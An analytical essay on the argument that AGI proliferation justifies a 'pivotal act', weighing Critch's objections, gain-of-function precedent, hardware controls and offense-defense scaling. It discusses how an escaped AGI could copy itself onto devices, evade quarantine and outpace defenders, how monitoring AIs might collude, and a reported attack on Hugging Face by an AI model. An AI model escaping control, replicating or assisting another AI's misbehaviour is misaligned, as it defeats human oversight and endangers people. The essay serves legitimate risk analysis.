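Proponents expect filters, sensors and sterilisation to stop engineered pathogens, and large numbers of interceptors to stop missiles. If some invention would still let a small group destroy everyone, the larger and richer side would probably discover it first and could ban it.

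Experiments with the board game Hex suggest how much greater resources help in a contest. Andy Jones, an AI researcher, trained programs of different sizes to play the game and found that, over a wide range, a program needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two games out of three. The odds would be the same if each side drew one random number for every unit of computing power and the highest number won. Under this model, a side with 40 chips would beat a side with 100,000 about once in 2,500 contests. The figure is only an illustration, because a real conflict has no fixed rules and a newcomer might avoid any direct contest.

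*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if society could stop a hostile superintelligence while it was trying to do harm, it would also be protected against one that obeyed a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. Even open-source AI would then no longer threaten human survival. The essay is less optimistic than a RAND paper it discusses, which claims that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence.

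Critics reply that some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. No wall can withstand every bomb, so a more intelligent defender might gain only more warning or more places to hide. Nuclear states face the same problem and have relied on the threat of retaliation to deter attacks. But that threat might not deter an AGI, which might have copies that retaliation could not reach and might not care what happened to anyone else.

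Defences also take time to build, and an AI may be able to cause a catastrophe before any AI can protect the world from one. Even aligned AIs would need permission to install sensors everywhere or build millions of interceptors, and people might reasonably refuse. A careless developer could also be ahead of more careful ones. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased OpenAI model, so outside defenders may sometimes face a system newer than their own.

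The defending AIs might also be misaligned. If companies train their models in similar ways, the models may share a flaw, and an AI assigned to watch for misbehaviour might overlook or even assist it. METR ran this risk when it used one of the attacking models to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Using several independently trained defenders would reduce the risk, but the defence would still work only if enough of them were trustworthy.

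### Which side gains as both improve

AI might also help attackers by supplying expert labour. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, mainly because expert human labour is scarce. AI will ease that shortage for attackers, but it could do the same for defenders, so its effect on the balance between them is uncertain.

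Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied this kind of problem in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), which models what happens in ground invasions and cyberattacks when both sides invest more. In both models, added investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough. In an invasion, a small defending army leaves gaps in its front that a somewhat larger invading force can exploit, but a large one can cover the whole front.

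A simplified calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender independently finds and repairs each one with probability *r*. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

100 × *a* × (1 − *r*).

| Share the attacker finds | Share the defender repairs | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
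| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 99% | 50% | about 50 |

As both sides improve from 10 to 50 per cent, the attacker gains, because it finds many more flaws and the defender still misses half. Further improvement by both sides helps the defender, which eventually leaves almost no flaws to find. In the last row, the attacker is as good as in the row above, but a weaker defender leaves it fifty times as many usable flaws.

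The calculation treats the two sides' searches for flaws as independent. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. The calculation also assumes that repairs take effect before the attacker can use a flaw. A careful bank might manage that, but the owner of a cheap television box may never install an update. A single usable flaw is enough if it lets the attacker reach a target where the damage would be catastrophic, so defenders need separate barriers around such targets.

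### An equal and a far superior opponent

Suppose a careless builder loses control of an AGI that is as capable as the defenders' best AI, and that each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws in well-maintained systems. The AGI survives by copying itself onto neglected household devices. The defenders have more computing power and can run as many copies of their own AI as their data centres will hold. They can also see money leaving accounts and investigate break-ins at important sites. The likely result is a long and expensive crime problem, unless the AGI can obtain something like a pathogen for which no defences exist yet.

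If this AGI could not copy itself, its opponents could stop it by switching off one system. Copying therefore makes the problem last much longer, but doesn't by itself let the AGI defeat opponents who are equally capable and much better supplied.

If the escaped AGI is far ahead, still finding 99 per cent of the flaws when the defenders find only half, it can enter many of the data centres that were supposed to give the defenders their advantage. It may also discover kinds of attack that they have not thought of, or persuade people to help it. Quarantining customers and blocking traffic would work only until it found a way around these measures. With many copies, it would be extremely hard to remove.

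An AGI that was equally far ahead but could not copy itself would still be dangerous. It could control hijacked machines remotely, as the agents did on Hugging Face's servers, and hire people for physical work. It might also remain so useful to its builder that nobody wanted to switch it off. People would have the important advantage that destroying a single system would end its planning, but they would first have to realise that it was an opponent.

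The gap in capability therefore affects the outcome more than copying does, and its likely size depends on how AI progresses. If capability rises gradually and leading developers keep their systems under control, a careless builder who arrives two years later will probably produce an AGI weaker than those already in use. If one system suddenly moves far ahead, perhaps by improving itself, it may have no equal. So Premise 3 is most plausible for the first AGI to reach a new level of capability and much less plausible for the fiftieth, and the order in which misaligned systems appear may matter more than the number of builders.

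## The argument tested premise by premise

Defenders of the proliferation argument usually mention self-replication and autonomy to answer the objection that it would have applied equally to nuclear weapons. But these properties of the machine do little to settle the argument's premises about people, such as how many of them can build AGI and whether governments can stop them.

### What the properties add to each premise

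Premise 1 is that the ability to build AGI will spread. Whether it does depends on the price of chips and on how quickly methods become public, and it would be just as likely to spread if no AI could copy itself. An escaped AGI might spread the ability a little further, since anyone who found a copy on a server would have its weights without paying to train them, but this could happen only after someone had already lost control of an AGI.

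Autonomy matters more to premise 2, that at least one builder produces a misaligned AGI, because it means a catastrophe no longer requires anyone with bad intentions. But how often builders fail depends on how hard alignment is, and an AGI that could not copy itself would be just as likely to be misaligned.

Self-replication and autonomy are the main support for premise 3, that one misaligned AGI is enough, because they make an AGI hard to remove. But the AGI would probably still lose to equally capable opponents with far more computers, so premise 3 also depends on the AGI being well ahead of whoever is trying to stop it.

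Premise 4 is that treaties, policing, deterrence and defence will all fail. Self-replication and autonomy weaken deterrence most, because threats cannot prevent honest mistakes and there may be nothing to retaliate against if an AGI has copies in many countries. They also make policing and defence harder after an escape. Treaties and chip controls apply earlier, while a builder still has to buy processors and run a data centre, and there is no AGI yet to evade inspections. Whether inspections would work depends mostly on governments, so defenders of the premise have to argue separately that treaties and chip controls will fail.

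Premise 5, that an aligned AI could prevent the catastrophe, does not follow from premise 3. If a misaligned AGI could overpower everyone, an aligned one presumably could too, but preventing a disaster is often harder than causing one. Someone who can start a pandemic, for example, cannot necessarily stop it. A misaligned AGI would have to succeed only once, while an aligned one would have to find every unsafe project, stop it without doing comparable harm, and keep doing so. Its builders would also have to finish in time and know that it was aligned, and neither follows from an AGI's ability to copy itself or plan.

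### The same argument about bombs and pathogens

The nuclear and biological versions of the argument fail at different premises.

| Premise | Nuclear weapon | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The ability spreads | Holds, but slowly, because fissile material is scarce | Holds, and the ability spreads more easily |
| 2. Someone fails | Usually needs a decision to launch, though a false alarm can prompt one | Holds, since a leak needs no decision |
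| 3. One failure is enough | Fails, since one bomb destroys one city | Holds for devastation in Bostrom's sense, but probably not for extinction |
| 4. Ordinary measures fail | Doubtful, with nine nuclear states and no use in war since 1945 | Unsettled |
| 5. A friendly version could prevent it | Fails, except as a threat | Fails for any known pathogen |

A critic could repair the third premise of the nuclear version by supposing that one launch starts a full exchange. But the catastrophe would then depend on other governments deciding to retaliate, and leaders can reconsider those decisions or agree in advance on ways to avoid them. A misaligned AGI might cause a catastrophe without any such decisions by others.

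The conclusion of the nuclear version had serious supporters. John von Neumann, who designed the self-reproducing machine described earlier, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. An attack would certainly have killed many people, to prevent a nuclear war that has so far not happened. Critics can fairly ask whether people who call for a pivotal act are making the same mistake. The outcome shows how much harm people could do by acting on the first four premises when they seem convincing, though it doesn't prove that von Neumann misjudged the odds.

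The biological version is harder for defenders to dismiss. It holds through premise 3 if the feared outcome is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, and pointing out that AGI copies itself doesn't answer it, because pathogens also replicate. Defenders can still say that only AGI threatens extinction, or that no virologist has had a pathogen that could stop other laboratories. If the second answer is right, people may have avoided a pivotal act in biology only because they lacked the means.

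### Critch's objection

Some critics, including the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, accept that AGI could be far worse than a bomb but still reject the conclusion. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction if its builders don't align it very carefully. He also agrees that if the first AGI is safe but other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. He would only change the wording to say that "the world", rather than the leading group, allows those projects to continue.

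Critch denies that the leading group should therefore use its AGI to destroy its rivals' hardware. He argues that a company on the way to AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first, and can show them to sceptical, influential outsiders who can help bring in regulation. In his view, people who favour such a "pivotal act" wrongly assume that the company has to do everything itself. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated one, though he thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

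He also argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. These employees would find it hard to work with other institutions and, as the company grew, to trust each other. If they got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a rival could stop them. Rivals would hear of the plan from departing staff and might fear for their property or even their safety. They would then race harder and take more risks, which would make premise 2 more likely to come true.

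Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear sources of electromagnetic pulses, for use against an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a country developing one recklessly. But he objects to AGI companies planning to build and use these weapons themselves, partly because the AGI directing the attack might be deceptive or misaligned in a way its builders had not noticed.

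The defenders' reply about self-replication doesn't address Critch's objections, because he already grants that one unsafe AGI could kill everyone. He disputes premise 4 and whether the conclusion follows.

### Gain-of-function research as a precedent

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered Critch in a comment on the post. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an infectious agent to make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. The world had seen frightening demonstrations of this research and had plenty of ideas for regulating it, but had not banned it. So Wentworth asked why governments would act together when an AI company demonstrated something alarming. He considered biology the easier case, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and nobody makes a fortune from the research.

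Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act without considering the consequences of planning it. Wentworth answered that one has to compare aiming for a unilateral act with aiming for an agreed one. He thought aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of carrying out a pivotal act "by multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how others would react. Neither gave figures to support his view.

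A simple calculation helps to explain their disagreement. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe if no company plans a pivotal act. Suppose that a plan succeeds with probability *s* and then removes the danger, but that if it fails, the chance of catastrophe rises to *c′* because of the racing and fear it caused. The plan reduces the danger only if (1 − *s*)*c′* is less than *c*, which means that

*s* > 1 − *c*/*c′*.

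If *c* is 50 per cent and *c′* is 60, the plan needs more than a 17 per cent chance of success. If *c* is 95 per cent and *c′* is 97, it needs only a little over 2 per cent. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can therefore accept most of Critch's points about harm and still favour the plan, because the risk is already so high that the plan could add little to it. But if a treaty had one chance in 100,000 of success and a pivotal act one in 1,000, the pivotal act would be far more likely to succeed than the treaty and still fall short of even the 2 per cent threshold.

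Wentworth's example has also become less clear-cut since 2022. In July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. National Institutes of Health director Bhattacharya called this the first explicit prohibition (*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026), although a moratorium had paused funding for some of the work from 2014 to 2017. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026).

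The ban has large gaps. According to Mondaq, research that is only potentially dangerous can still get funding after a review. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that the policy currently covers only federally supported work, while a working group considers what to do about private research. The law firm Jones Day (2026) quotes the government's concession that it needs new legislation to stop all such research by American organisations. The policy also comes from a single government, whereas Wentworth asked about governments acting jointly.

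Even before 2026, governments regulated the research without banning it. In testimony to the US Senate, Wolinetz (2024) described rules that officials had revised for more than twenty years with advice from outside experts, and that influenced many other governments. Officials wrote each set of rules in response to an obvious threat at the time. Governments may also have avoided a ban because they wanted the research, which isn't necessarily a failure to govern it. In a statement quoted by CIDRAP, the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down some of the research covered by the new policy would make it harder for the country to respond to future outbreaks.

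It would be just as wrong to conclude that the world can live with such risks. If the research had a 3 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophic pandemic, the world would still have a 54 per cent chance of avoiding one for twenty years. Some people also suspect that this kind of research started the COVID-19 pandemic, though its origin remains disputed.

So the precedent shows that alarming demonstrations do not quickly produce a worldwide ban. This supports premise 4 if any single builder would be fatal, because a ban with gaps would then achieve almost nothing. The support is much weaker if each builder has only a small chance of failure. A partial ban might reduce the number of builders from fifty to five, which in the earlier example cut the chance of at least one misaligned AGI from about 92 to 23 per cent.

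Gain-of-function research is also only one case. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, at considerable cost to its own companies. It did so mainly to stay ahead of a rival, which is a poor basis for a joint agreement, but the controls show that a government may treat AI much more seriously than gain-of-function research.

### A remedy with the same dangerous properties

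In his June 2022 sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky infers that the AI has to be powerful, whereas Critch takes this as a reason no single institution should attempt the act.

The example of burning all the world's GPUs shows how much power the task would take. The AI would have to find millions of chips, including hidden ones, and destroy them before governments could respond. Readers of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* pointed out that this would not be enough, because governments would treat the AI's owners as enemies and rebuild the chip factories. The AI would also have to defend itself and stop new chips from being made. One reader thought the owners would in effect have to become a world government.

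An AI that could do this would plan against opponents, take control of vast resources and act faster than people could approve its steps. It might also have to copy itself, or build machines that copied themselves. The careless builder's AGI is dangerous because of these same properties.

The resemblance does not refute the argument. A police officer may carry the same gun as a robber, and people accept this because they trust the officer more. But it is hard to know whether to trust the AI. Suppose careful builders have a test that passes every aligned AGI and one in five misaligned ones. If 30 per cent of the systems they build are misaligned, a system that passes has about an 8 per cent chance of being misaligned. If 90 per cent are misaligned, the chance is 64 per cent. Pessimism about alignment therefore strengthens premise 2 but weakens premise 5. If several companies have such an AI,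 the first to use it may be the one that most overestimates the quality of its own work.

In a similar case from biology, one commenter on Critch's post imagined a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses, and thought releasing it would obviously be right. If it worked, it would save a great many lives. But it would spread without an operator, and its designers could not recall it if they had missed a defect.

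Defenders answer that an AI for a pivotal act would not need every dangerous ability. It might be excellent at one kind of engineering and know little about people, politics or computer security. Its builders could give it a task with a clear end, then check the design it produced before anyone built it. This is how MIRI hoped to keep the system's capabilities to a minimum. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* compares the approach to giving phone apps as few permissions as practical. Developers could, for example, leave computer code out of the training data. The commenter expects almost any alignment method to fail if the AI becomes powerful enough, and so thinks every unnecessary ability adds risk.

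Suppose a limited AI designs tiny machines that destroy GPUs, are hard to eradicate and do nothing else, and people release them. The AI never acts, and the machines, like a virus, cannot plan. This is the defenders' best case, because the task is clear. But people would try to get around the machines, and one of Critch's readers expected them to make processors that the machines did not recognise as GPUs. Someone would then have to keep designing new machines faster than the chip makers could respond. The task would no longer have a clear end, and an AI doing it would have to model its opponents, which the restrictions were supposed to make unnecessary.

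Another proposal is to have a limited AI scan the brains of trustworthy people and simulate them at high speed, so that they could spend the equivalent of many years on the problem. This would leave the judgment to human minds. But an AI that understood the brain well enough to do this might have to be quite general, and anyone able to run fast simulations of people could probably also build an AI that surpassed them.

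A limited system is more plausible if it only has to delay other projects for a year or two while governments reach an agreement. The plan would then depend on the agreement, and premise 4 would have to be at least partly false.

### Alternatives to a pivotal act

Someone who accepts the first three premises doesn't have to leave the response to one company. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes a pivotal act from a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each make part of a large change. Critch admits that a pivotal process would require solving many coordination problems, and doesn't claim that people will succeed. A commenter on the Forum copy of his earlier post objects that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", since a worried researcher may have no way to make the United Nations care. Another commenter there describes a trade-off in which the less technical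 ability a plan needs, the more political ability it needs. A pivotal act relies almost entirely on technical ability, while an international halt relies almost entirely on politics.

| Alternative | What has to work | Does it need an aligned AGI? | Effect of copying and planning by an AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | States agree, find secret projects and enforce the limit for years | No | None, as long as nobody builds one |
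| Hardware controls | Authorities track powerful chips and inspect large data centres | No | Small before training, large once someone has the weights |
| Widespread defence | Owners secure their computers, and defenders detect and answer new attacks | Perhaps | Large, because the opponent can adapt |

An international halt has the great advantage of not requiring premise 5, so it avoids the risk that the remedy is itself misaligned. By 2023, Yudkowsky was asking for such a limit. The main weakness of a halt is that it would become harder to enforce over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for AGI every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 after ten years. States would have to keep lowering the limit, and secret projects would become easier to hide. A halt could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to make progress on alignment.

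Hardware controls could enforce a halt or only reduce the number of builders. Biology has a comparable checkpoint in the companies that make DNA to order, which *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) calls the last one before a dangerous molecule exists. From 13 October 2026, an American standard required these companies to screen for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

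Chips are easier to control than DNA in one respect, because an inspector can begin by counting them, whereas a DNA company has to recognise a dangerous sequence among harmless ones. The inspector must still find out what the chips are doing, since the same data centre can run weather forecasts or train an AGI.

Self-replication and autonomy affect widespread defence more than they affect the other alternatives. In his sequel, Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that physically disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Different states and companies would design, build and install the parts. In a comment, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what force they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked of burning GPUs to be frank that such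 measures are frightening, and that he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague.

The emitters would need a very low error rate. If the network checked ten million machines a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would destroy ten innocent owners' machines every day. Another commenter argued that any system able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complex, and therefore open to hacking. An AGI could then hide from the network or turn it against other people's machines. Spreading the work among many institutions would make it harder for one of them to seize control, but the network could still be hacked.

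A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggested a milder form of defence, in which a leading project with a safe AI could supply vaccines against new viruses, help rivals reach compromises, and shut down another AI only if it was actively trying to harm many people. This would break far fewer norms than destroying every project in advance. But the safe AI would have to wait for an attack to begin, so the plan would work only if the first attack was not decisive.
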